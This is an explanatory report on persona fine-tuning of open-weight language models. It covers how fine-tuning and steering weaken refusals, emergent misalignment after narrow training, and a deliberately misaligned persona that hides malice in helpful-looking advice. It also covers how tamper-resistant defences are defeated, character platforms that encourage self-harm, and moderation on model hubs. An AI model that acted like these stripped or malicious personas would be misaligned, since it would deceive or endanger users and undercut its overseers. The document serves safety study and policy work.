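The results also vary with the base model. In a smaller group of models built on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, Han and Takahashi found no average drop in safety, but the models refused more harmless requests than the original did. A persona maker who had heard that fine-tuning makes models too compliant might not think to test for this.

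The sample is small and favours well-documented models. The researchers began with about 2,700 models derived from four base models, then used keyword filters, automated reading of model cards and manual review to choose a varied set. Developers who document their models well may also train them more carefully. None of the models in the table was built as a persona, so the figures do not show whether training a model to be cruel or seductive carries an extra risk.

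It is hard to predict from a dataset how much safety an adapter will lose. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, the loss depends partly on how similar the new data are to the developer's safety-training data, which open-weight developers rarely publish. Training on a character's dialogue can weaken the model's refusals even if the maker has removed every offensive line. A maker can check more directly by running the same harmful requests through the model before and after training, and could publish the results in an evaluation record.

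### Filtering dangerous knowledge from pre-training data

Because refusals are so easy to remove, some developers filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that a model without refusals still lacks the knowledge to help. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject, which takes much more data and effort than exposing knowledge it already has.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best for whole fields of science. Several teams have used it to reduce what models know about biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps (parameter updates) of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, but could still use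 dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Filtering has also failed at least once, when researchers applied a version of it to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues suspect the details of the filter matter a lot. They also doubt that filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on much of the same knowledge.

For persona adapters, the main limitation of filtering training data is that it doesn't produce durable refusals. Casper and colleagues report that removing text that is toxic or related to a general disposition protects a model much less durably than removing a technical subject. Playing a character that bullies a user or encourages self-harm takes no specialist knowledge, and a model can learn the necessary language from ordinary fiction. So filtering could limit the damage from a persona adapter used to ask about pathogens,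 but it would do little to prevent the harms most closely connected with companionship and role-play.

### Tamper-resistant training

Developers can also try to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model by repeatedly fine-tuning a copy as an attacker would, measuring how much of the safeguard remained, and adjusting the original so that more of the safeguard would survive the next attack. They reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

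Hundreds of steps is a short training run. A hobbyist who trains a persona on 10,000 conversations, 16 at a time, takes 625 steps to go through them once. The comparison is rough, because hostile and harmless training aren't equally damaging, but an attacker can easily train for longer. A later study of such defences, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat protections that had looked strong in their developers' own tests.

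Some defences address the weakness in the opening tokens by trying to stop fine-tuning from changing how a reply begins. *Safety Offset Learning* describes an attack that gets around these defences even though all the requests in its training data are harmless. A developer can prepare for the attacks it has thought of, but when someone invents a new one, it cannot update the copies people have already downloaded.

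### Safety patches after fine-tuning

A patch is for someone who has received a modified model and wants to restore its refusals. Han and Takahashi built theirs from the same kind of direction that others use to remove refusals. They extracted the direction once from the developer's safety-trained model and stored it as an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. The same file can strengthen refusals in many models with the same base, without retraining.

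On the Llama models, the patch raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss of 4.9, so the patched models were on average safer than Meta's chat version by this measure. The patch had little effect on how often they refused harmless requests, and it didn't restore the lost knowledge and reasoning. On the Qwen models, the patch also raised safety above the original's level, but it increased unnecessary refusals or reduced general ability more than it did on the Llama models.

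SafetyLock, an earlier patch that uses activation steering, had a larger reported effect. Han and Takahashi note that its developers reported a drop in harmful responses from about 60% to less than 1% in models trained on toxic data. The developers tested it on models they had fine-tuned themselves, whereas Han and Takahashi used models from strangers, often with incomplete descriptions of the training.

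Neither patch can restrain a user who doesn't want it. Han and Takahashi designed theirs so that an operator can detach it as easily as any other adapter, and they don't claim that it resists attackers who know about it or can edit the weights. Further fine-tuning may also weaken a patch by shifting the refusal direction it relies on. Han and Takahashi warn that publishing such adapters also carries a risk, because people can use the same direction to weaken refusals.

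Patches are therefore most useful to application developers and companies that want a persona but also want the model to refuse dangerous requests. To choose the right patch, they must know which base model the persona's maker used, which may be hard to find out once someone has merged and renamed the model.

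## Does giving a model a persona make it less safe?

Training a model to play a character often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the character. Villain personas are usually less safe than benign ones, although a kind persona can also be risky. The studies described here tested characters that researchers trained or prompted themselves, and characters on commercial character sites. None tested persona adapters that hobbyists had published.

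### How researchers train a persona

*Open Character Training* (November 2025) describes a three-stage method. The researchers first write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. One statement in the humorous persona's constitution, for example, has the assistant acknowledge its own imperfections with humour.

The second stage is preference training. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution as a system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The student model answers the same questions without the constitution. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the student to make answers like the teacher's more likely and answers like its own less likely.

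In the third stage, the student writes its own training data. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. These 12,000 transcripts fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out. Each round of training produces a LoRA adapter, and the researchers combine the two into one.

The researchers trained 11 personas on each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Most personas set a style, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three concern values. One puts human flourishing first, one loves all living beings, and one is deliberately "misaligned" and hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

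Because models' descriptions of their own personalities are unreliable, the researchers measured what they call revealed preferences. They offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without saying which, and gave it an ordinary user's question. Another model judged which trait the answer displayed. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to calculate a score for each trait, similar to a chess rating. Training raised the scores of traits that the constitution described and lowered the scores of their opposites. It also made the three models more alike. With the loving persona, the average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

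The researchers then told the models to drop any role-play, to test whether the personas would persist. A classifier could still recognise the trained personas more reliably, on average, than personas produced by a system prompt or activation steering. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual voice, and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. This stability helps someone who wants a consistent character, but it also means that a user may not be able to make a model drop a harmful persona through conversation.

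The experiments did not measure compliance with harmful requests. In one example, five persona versions of Llama all decline to say where to buy steroids, each in its own style, but a single question is very weak evidence. The researchers announced the release of the adapters for every model and persona on Hugging Face, including the misaligned persona. In their ethics statement, however, they say they gate access to the weights.

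### Role-play training and refusals

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on a different character, and gave them the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test. The role-play versions refused 74.78% of the requests on average, compared with 98.46% for the original model.

Refusal rates varied widely around the average, depending on the character. The version trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. Stephen Hawking refused 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94.0%. The general safety loss from fine-tuning cannot explain the 70-point gap between Krueger and Queen Catherine, so the content of the role must matter a great deal.

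The base model matters too. For ten of the characters, Zhao and colleagues compared three models on three sets of harmful requests. They also tested their own training method, which is designed to preserve refusals.

| Model | Refusals before training | After ordinary role-play training | After safety-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
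| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The safety-aware method checks each line of a character's dialogue against two prompts, one describing the character and one telling the model to be unsafe. If the line is more likely under the unsafe prompt, the method keeps the model's behaviour on that line close to the original model's. This restored more than half of the lost refusals on every model, with almost no change in role-play scores. The figures in the table are for full fine-tuning, but Zhao and colleagues report that their method also did better than the alternatives with LoRA. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) likewise treats villains as a special case, in which convincing role-play conflicts with safety.

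Choosing a pleasant persona isn't enough to avoid the problem. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training a model to be warm made it easier for users to get harmful output from it. They suspect that models represent warmth and compliance in similar ways. To fix this, they rewrote the training conversations so that the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays warm while calming things down. Across four models, this led to less harmful output than ordinary warmth training and kept the friendly tone.

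### Emergent misalignment

A model can also start giving malicious or deceptive answers to harmless questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this broad misconduct after narrow training "emergent misalignment".

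Domingues and colleagues measured how much misconduct increased with 104 LoRA adapters, which they made by training eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and excluded items on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the increase in misconduct as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, a model whose misconduct rate rises from 50% to 60% scores 0.2, because the rate rose by 10 of a possible 50 points.

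Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and five of the other six models scored between about 0.2 and 0.3. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained adapters on the same questions with good answers. These adapters scored close to zero, so the content of the answers caused the change. The highest and lowest scores are harder to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, the adapters left much of the network untouched, and other kinds of training might still change its behavior.

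*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that the problem is less common. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, whereas Domingues and colleagues trained each adapter once. The misconduct appeared after the model had nearly finished learning its task, and stopping training earlier eliminated it while preserving 93% of task performance on average. Early stopping was less dependable with medical data, preventing a spread into untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

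The effects of training on a bad character appear to spread further than those of training on bad information. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write an "evil" assistant's answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, with 6,000 answers in each field. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers and, for comparison, on advice that was wrong but not malicious. The models trained on wrong advice scored close to zero for malicious intent, and those trained on the evil character scored much higher. That difference is expected, since the evil character's answers were themselves malicious, but the character also appeared in fields outside its training data. The evil trait carried over less strongly than a tendency to flatter or to invent facts confidently.

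The evil models also kept almost all their general knowledge, so a maker who ran only a standard ability test would not have noticed a problem. The misaligned persona in *Open Character Training* was easier to spot. Its Llama version fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, possibly because its constitution called for misleading answers.

Researchers disagree about why training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on other tasks. One theory is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and that later training selects one of them as the assistant. On this theory, training on insecure code strengthens a malicious character because such code fits that character better than it fits a competent assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes supporting evidence from a "toxic persona" feature, which activates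 on quotations from morally questionable characters. Researchers could increase or reduce emergent misalignment by strengthening or suppressing the feature. The paper also proposes that fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

### Persona vectors, prompts and steering

*Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) explains that persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy and maliciousness. Su and colleagues used one to measure how far fine-tuning had moved a model's activations in the "evil" direction, and found that training data that produced a larger shift also produced more evil behaviour. This is a correlation, and the method only detects traits for which somebody has made a vector.

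A trait's name is also a poor guide to its effect on safety. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, defined 25 personas by standard personality traits and tested them on about 380 harmful prompts. They applied each persona with a system prompt, with a prompt that included harmless sample dialogue, and with steering. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers.

| Model | System prompt | Prompt with sample dialogue | Steering |
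|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Without a persona, Llama gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of the prompts. With a highly conscientious and agreeable persona, it gave unsafe answers to 3.8% when the researchers used a system prompt and 81.8% when they used steering, even after they had matched the strength of the two methods. In Llama, the direction for conscientiousness points away from the direction for refusal, so strengthening one weakens the other. The study did not test adapters, but its results are a good reason not to assume that an adapter is safe just because a character card for the same persona is.

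Prompted personas may also become safer as a conversation goes on. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona at first followed more harmful requests, and refused more harmless ones, than the same models without a persona. Over a long conversation, they refused unsafe requests at closer to the normal rate. A trained persona that resists attempts to break character might not become safer in this way.

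### Personas that make a model safer

A persona can increase refusals as well as reduce them. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" system prompt raised refusals on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) notes that positive persona prompts offered only limited protection in earlier studies, and instead trains a safe role into the model's parameters.

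In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a good counterpart to emergent misalignment. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained to be helpful but not safe. They then wrote four constitutions, one each for consequentialism, Kantian duty and virtue ethics, and a fourth for an assistant that defers to human authority. They trained each new model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety answers that followed one of the constitutions.

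Eight of the models were trained on safety answers from only one category, either harassment or illegal acts. They still became significantly safer across a broad test, and improved even in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data, such as weapons for the harassment models. Their answers also reflected the beliefs in their constitutions, so the consequentialist model agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about absolute duties. The constitutions that worked best with broad safety training did not always work best with narrow training. Since the original model had no safety training, the experiment does not show that an ethical persona would improve a model that already refuses harmful requests well.

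### Why are character platforms less safe?

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 16 commercial sites, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chub AI. On each site, they chose 100 popular characters and 100 others, and divided 5,000 difficult safety questions among the characters in each group. An automated judge rated 65.1% of the platforms' answers unsafe, compared with an average of 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 85% of a sample of 500 answers.

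This 47-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of personas, because the researchers ran the general-purpose models without characters, while the platforms use their own models, many fine-tuned for less restricted conversation, and their own instructions and filters. Results also varied widely between platforms, from just under 39% unsafe answers on LoveScape to about 80% on Joyland.

Comparing characters on the same site better shows how much the persona contributes. Cruel, vain or corrupt characters gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than their site's average, and humble, optimistic or diplomatic ones about 10 points less often. Personality therefore makes a substantial difference, but even if every character were as safe as the humble ones, the average rate of unsafe answers would still be about 55%, three times the rate for general-purpose models. Most of the gap probably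 comes from what all the characters on a site share, such as the model, the site's settings and the instruction to play a role at all.

Separating these causes requires running the same model under the same settings, with and without a character. Li and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B, and their system prompts added 14 points on average. That increase is much smaller than the platforms' 47-point gap, though the comparison is rough because they used different questions.

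Commercial incentives may contribute. Popular characters were less safe than others on 13 of the 16 sites, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safeguards could make popular characters less appealing, which would give sites a reason not to adopt them.

### Harms to users

*Character Flaws* (2025), by Graphika, a company that studies online communities, surveys harmful chatbot characters. Graphika searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for characters active at the end of January 2025. It counted characters on platforms and downloadable character cards, not adapters, though it found that some creators also ran fine-tuned models on their own computers.

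The largest category was the sexualisation of minors. Graphika found more than 10,000 characters that were labelled as sexualised minors or offered role-play involving them, nearly all on Chub AI. The analysts did not talk to these characters, so the count covers what creators advertised, not what the models produced. Characters based on violent extremists were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any platform. They included Nazis and real mass shooters, and many of the mass shooter characters were made for sexual role-play. Other characters impersonated celebrities or victims of violence, which also raises questions about rights in a person's likeness.

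Members of eating-disorder and self-harm communities made characters to encourage their own disordered eating and self-harm. Some acted as sympathetic friends and others as abusive coaches. When an analyst claimed to be on a 48-hour water fast, one "buddy" character gave a delighted reply. Several of these characters had thousands of recorded chats.

There is less evidence about how personas affect the people who use them. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after extensive conversations with characters on Character.AI, but Zhao and colleagues noted in 2025 that no definitive evidence directly linked the AI to his death. Research on dependence mostly concerns companion apps, which typically give each user one long-term character. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which very active users tended to treat the chatbot as a person and confide negative feelings, and companion chatbots usually went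 along with harmful requests. Vulnerable people seem to be drawn to these apps, so it is hard to tell how much of their distress the apps cause.

### Dark fiction and safety failures

Many people want frightening or immoral characters in their stories, and this is a legitimate use of a language model. Wei and colleagues say that a world of inoffensive characters "would lack depth", and they do not want platforms to eliminate every unsafe conversation. Automated tests can count a murderer's threats against another character as failures, even when the story requires them. Refusal rates have a similar weakness, because a model playing Freddy Krueger can answer a request for bomb instructions with a threat that contains no instructions.

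Fiction is a much weaker defence when an answer would be useful outside the story. Wei and colleagues object to characters that give real-world advice on fraud and other crimes, and the platforms did worst on questions about security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, with median unsafe rates around 80%. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the trained models gave usable help with malicious requests far more often than the originals did when the prompts suited the evil character. An eating-disorder coach raises a different problem because it urges users to starve themselves.

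A test for persona adapters would therefore need to score practical help and encouragement of self-harm separately from unpleasantness, because a single misconduct score can hide such differences. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of adapters with identical scores on the usual eight-question test for emergent misalignment and found that 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misconduct.

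## How do model hubs moderate uploads, and what does removal achieve?

Model hubs can label, restrict or remove uploaded models and adapters. They rely heavily on complaints and often have to judge an upload by its description, because nobody can tell how a model behaves by reading its file. Removing a file stops new downloads from that page, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. Hubs have more control over tools that run on their own servers, because they can switch those off for everyone.

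The main disputes over language models have been about whole models, and the best evidence on bans comes from adapters for image generators, so both are imperfect guides to what would happen with persona adapters.

### Why is a model harder to moderate than a post?

A moderator can look at a post or picture and decide whether it breaks a rule. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) gives two reasons why models are harder to moderate. First, a model can contain material that nobody sees until somebody asks for it. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and GPT-J, an open model similar to GPT-3, memorised at least 1% of its training data. Second, models can produce material that never appeared in the data in that form, such as a biography that combines facts from several sources, or a voice speaking words that the person never said. The hub often can't see the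 training data, and even a moderator who had it might not be able to predict what the model would produce.

A model is a tool, and its harm depends on how people later use it. A model trained on hateful posts can help a researcher build a hate-speech detector, or help somebody run a harassment campaign. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a hub could base its decision on the use the maker intended, on misuse that has already happened, or on the uses the model makes possible. They compare these options to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (liability regardless of fault).

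Suppose somebody uploads an adapter that plays an abusive coach and urges users to starve themselves. A moderator could judge the maker's intent from the title and description. This is the easiest approach, but the uploader writes both and can leave out any evidence of intent, as many do. The hub can act on actual misuse only if somebody reports a harmful conversation and traces it to this adapter, which is difficult when people run the adapter in private. To judge what the adapter could do, a moderator has to load it with the right base model, test it and decide how much risk is acceptable. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), so its staff could not do this by hand for every upload.

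### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, required content to be lawful and not misleading but included little else about moderation. Gorwa and Veale report that an August 2022 policy set out what people could write in comments but only invited public discussion of models and datasets, and that in June 2023 the company replaced it with one set of rules for everything on the site. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the new rules treated consent as a core value, both in what users see and in how models represent people's identities.

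The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, last captured it on 21 October 2026 and had recorded no change since its first capture. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* covers the clauses on harm to people, which prohibit harassment, hate speech, terrorist content, any sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and content that "glorifies violence, suffering, or humiliation".

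These rules could cover a persona adapter that bullies its users. It is less clear whether they cover a convincing villain for a horror story, since moderators would have to decide whether the character glorifies violence or merely portrays it. An adapter that encourages self-harm would probably count as content that harms individuals, and the August 2023 version of the policy explicitly named the promotion of self-harm and suicide.

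The computer security rules in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Read literally, the second rule could cover many ordinary coding models, because they can also write malware if they don't refuse. In practice, moderators have to consider what the maker designed the model for. Neither rule mentions removing refusals, so a maker can argue that an uncensored model is a general tool that happens to answer more questions.

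Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside the listed categories as machine learning develops, as ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* shows. The company could therefore act against uncensored models without rewriting its policy, and makers cannot tell from the list whether their uploads are safe from removal.

One clause requires people to take appropriate steps, before they upload anything, to minimise the chance that others could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' index associates this clause with Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere. The clause is unusual because it concerns what a model could do, whatever its maker intended.

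### From a warning label to a ban

Anyone with an account can report a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion on the repository's page. This gives the maker a chance to respond but can also alert people who want to copy the file before it is removed. The company also accepts reports by email.

ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* reproduces the list of actions that Hugging Face's policy allows staff to take after a report. They can start by asking the maker to change the upload. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) adds that staff may also ask the maker to restrict access or make the repository private. In at least one case, the company has asked for a demonstration to be switched off.

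| Action | What changes for someone who wants the file |
|---|---|
| "Not For All Audiences" label | A warning appears, which the person can dismiss with one click |
| Lower ranking | The file is less visible in feeds and trending lists, but a direct link still works |
| Gated access | The person must accept conditions and may have to share contact details with the repository's owner |
| Disabled demo | The person has to run the model elsewhere and cannot try it in the browser |
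| Private or disabled repository | The public can no longer download the file from that page |
| Account suspension or termination | The maker can no longer publish from that account |

Gating creates a record of who obtained a file, which could help an investigator. But the repository's owner receives the contact details, and an owner who wants wide distribution has little reason to check them. Gating is more useful when the owner is cautious, like the research team that limited access to the weights of its deliberately misaligned persona. The record also doesn't cover what people do with the file afterwards.

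Hugging Face checks some uploads automatically. According to the *Hugging Face* page from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, a partner company scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. These scans would not detect an adapter that encourages a user to self-harm.

A maker who disagrees with a decision can complain by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. The hub promises in its policy to respond to complaints but sets no deadline.

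### GPT-4chan and the Xi Jinping voice models

Hugging Face had its first major dispute over a language model in the summer of 2022. A Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is associated with far-right extremism. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on the board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. It was a whole model rather than an adapter, but the fine-tuning, like a persona adapter, gave a general-purpose model the manner and opinions of a particular group.

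Gorwa and Veale quote a graduate student who prompted the online demo four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the model. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but said the model could stay if its maker added warnings and disabled the demo and one-click deployment. This compromise would have made the model harder for casual visitors to use but kept it available to researchers with the skill to run it. Staff eventually decided to block access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and people now make the same argument for uncensored models.

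Hugging Face's treatment of voice models in 2023 raised a different problem, inconsistency. The company removed models that could generate audio of China's president, Xi Jinping, singing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder said one was removed because the licence of the underlying software prohibited political use and Hugging Face's own rules prohibited impersonation without consent. But 404 Media found that the site still hosted models that did essentially the same for Joe Biden. The impersonation rule also applies to Biden, so it cannot explain the difference.

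It is also unclear who asked for the removals. Hugging Face published a partly redacted request for one model and none for another. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether the complaint came from a government, the software's developers or someone else. They note that the Xi models could produce legitimate satire, and that GitHub left many similar speech tools accessible in Europe after a Beijing industry association asked it to remove them in 2021.

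The case shows how a record of a model's origin can affect moderation. Staff could apply the software licence because they knew which software the voice model came from. If the model's maker had hidden this, staff could have relied only on the impersonation rule.

### Uncensored models in 2026

Uncensored models pose the same problem on a much larger scale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the site hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 models in 2026 modified by one method alone, "abliteration", up from about 600 in 2024. Both 2026 figures are lower than the 10a Labs total, which came from a wider search. They mostly cover whole models, and neither is a count of persona adapters.

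In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The removal fits the policy's ban on content designed to gain unauthorised access. But when Stokel-Walker checked in November, the same account still offered another GLM-5.3 model with its refusals removed, available to users who accepted certain conditions. The maker claimed this model refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts also advertised models for offensive security, and the makers of one said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and not the others.

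The removal suggests that the company considers how a maker describes a model. An uploader can avoid that kind of rule by choosing a blander name. If two files behave alike and the hub removes only the one with the incriminating title, it changes only how the model is advertised, because people can still do the same things with the other file. Judging files by their behaviour would be fairer, but the hub would have to test them and decide what to do about general models that can hack as well as write stories. The inconsistent treatment of models with similarly explicit descriptions is harder to defend, since moderators could find those models without running them.

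Hugging Face may also soon have a new owner. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for about $12.9 billion. As of 4 December, the deal had not closed, and Nvidia still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department was looking into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

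Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to models "from every model builder" and will not require Nvidia's hardware. An open platform can still have strict content rules, so this promise doesn't settle how Nvidia would treat uncensored models. As a much larger company, Nvidia might have more money for moderation and more reason to fear bad publicity. It also sells the chips on which people run these models.

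### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The clearest test of a ban involves image adapters. In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would no longer host models made to recreate real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the decision to payment processors, which did not want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models. Most were named after female celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities.

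Users downloaded models before the deadline, coordinated on a Discord channel with hundreds of members, and shared software for moving files in batches. By July, 404 Media had confirmed that more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* explains that many of these files were LoRA adapters, which users load with an image generator just as they load a persona adapter with a language model.

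Judging by the two figures, roughly a tenth of the deleted models were back on Hugging Face within about two months. This is a minimum, because people were still uploading and may have used other sites. The ban seems to have made most of the collection harder to obtain, at least for a while, but it did not eliminate the models. The people who moved them probably chose the ones they most wanted to keep.

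Casual visitors were also less likely to come across the copies on Hugging Face than the originals on Civitai. Uploaders gave the copies generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name did not bring them up. People who knew about the archive could still look up the original name on a separate website.

Generic names make moderation harder too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied deepfake tools through the metadata of thousands of downloadable model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai. That approach works when uploaders describe their files honestly, but it would miss an adapter called "Test model".

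Matching the files themselves would be more reliable. Civitai identifies each model by its SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a hub could check new uploads against the hashes of files banned by another hub and catch exact copies, whatever their names. Even a slight change to a file would change its hash and defeat the check, as would merging a banned persona adapter into its base model.

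Transformer found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the material. Its reporters sent Hugging Face a list of links, including models of an actress who appeared to be a teenager in the preview images. The company removed only some of the models and did not ban the prolific accounts. Its spokesperson said that staff were always working to identify prohibited content and encouraged people to report it. Banning those few accounts could have disrupted the archive more than removing individual links did. Because Hugging Face did not ban them, this case is evidence only of what Civitai's ban achieved alone, not of how much two hubs could achieve by enforcing the same rule.

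The rule was also in dispute, because Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly prohibit models of real people. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might want those for satire. The maker of a persona adapter that imitates a politician could raise a similar defence.

### Tools that run on the hub

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small web applications that let people use a model in a browser. Some run on hardware that the company rents out by the hour. Unlike a downloadable file, a Space passes the user's request and the model's answer through an online service, so the operator can check both. If the hub disables the Space, nobody can use it.

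In July 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, a study of image-editing Spaces. Researchers asked each of the models behind nine of the highest-ranked Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph. They made one plain request and did not try to get around safeguards. Seven models complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

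The researchers also audited nearly 500 Spaces and found evidence that 3% moderated their outputs. None moderated the prompts or images that users supplied. To measure demand, the team set up its own Spaces without advertising them as sexual. Of the requests they received, 73% were sexual, and 83% of these (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to sexualise someone, and 6.7% of all sexual requests involved a minor.

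Nine models are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, and visitors to an image-editing Space don't represent Hugging Face's users in general. The audit of nearly 500 Spaces is stronger evidence that safeguards were rare. Because the results concern image-editing tools, they are weak evidence of how often people misuse language models.

The findings drew political attention. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that France's high commissioner for children had referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service for reporting illegal online content. In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan (2026), the senior minority-party member of the Joint Economic Committee, sent Hugging Face a list of questions. She noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers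 used, but had said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. She asked what the company had tried and why it had not worked.

In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces to identify those that can produce nonconsensual intimate images. A hub could test popular applications this way and keep those that fail disabled until their operators add safeguards. The prototype doesn't disprove the company's claim, because testing an application once is different from checking every request it receives.

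The same approach could work for a chatbot that runs a persona adapter on the hub. Software could send it a fixed set of requests, such as ones about self-harm, and staff could review the worst responses. Disabling the chatbot would stop people from using it there, but they could still download the adapter if the hub left the file online. Delangue initially proposed this arrangement for GPT-4chan.

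### Does removing a file reduce harm?

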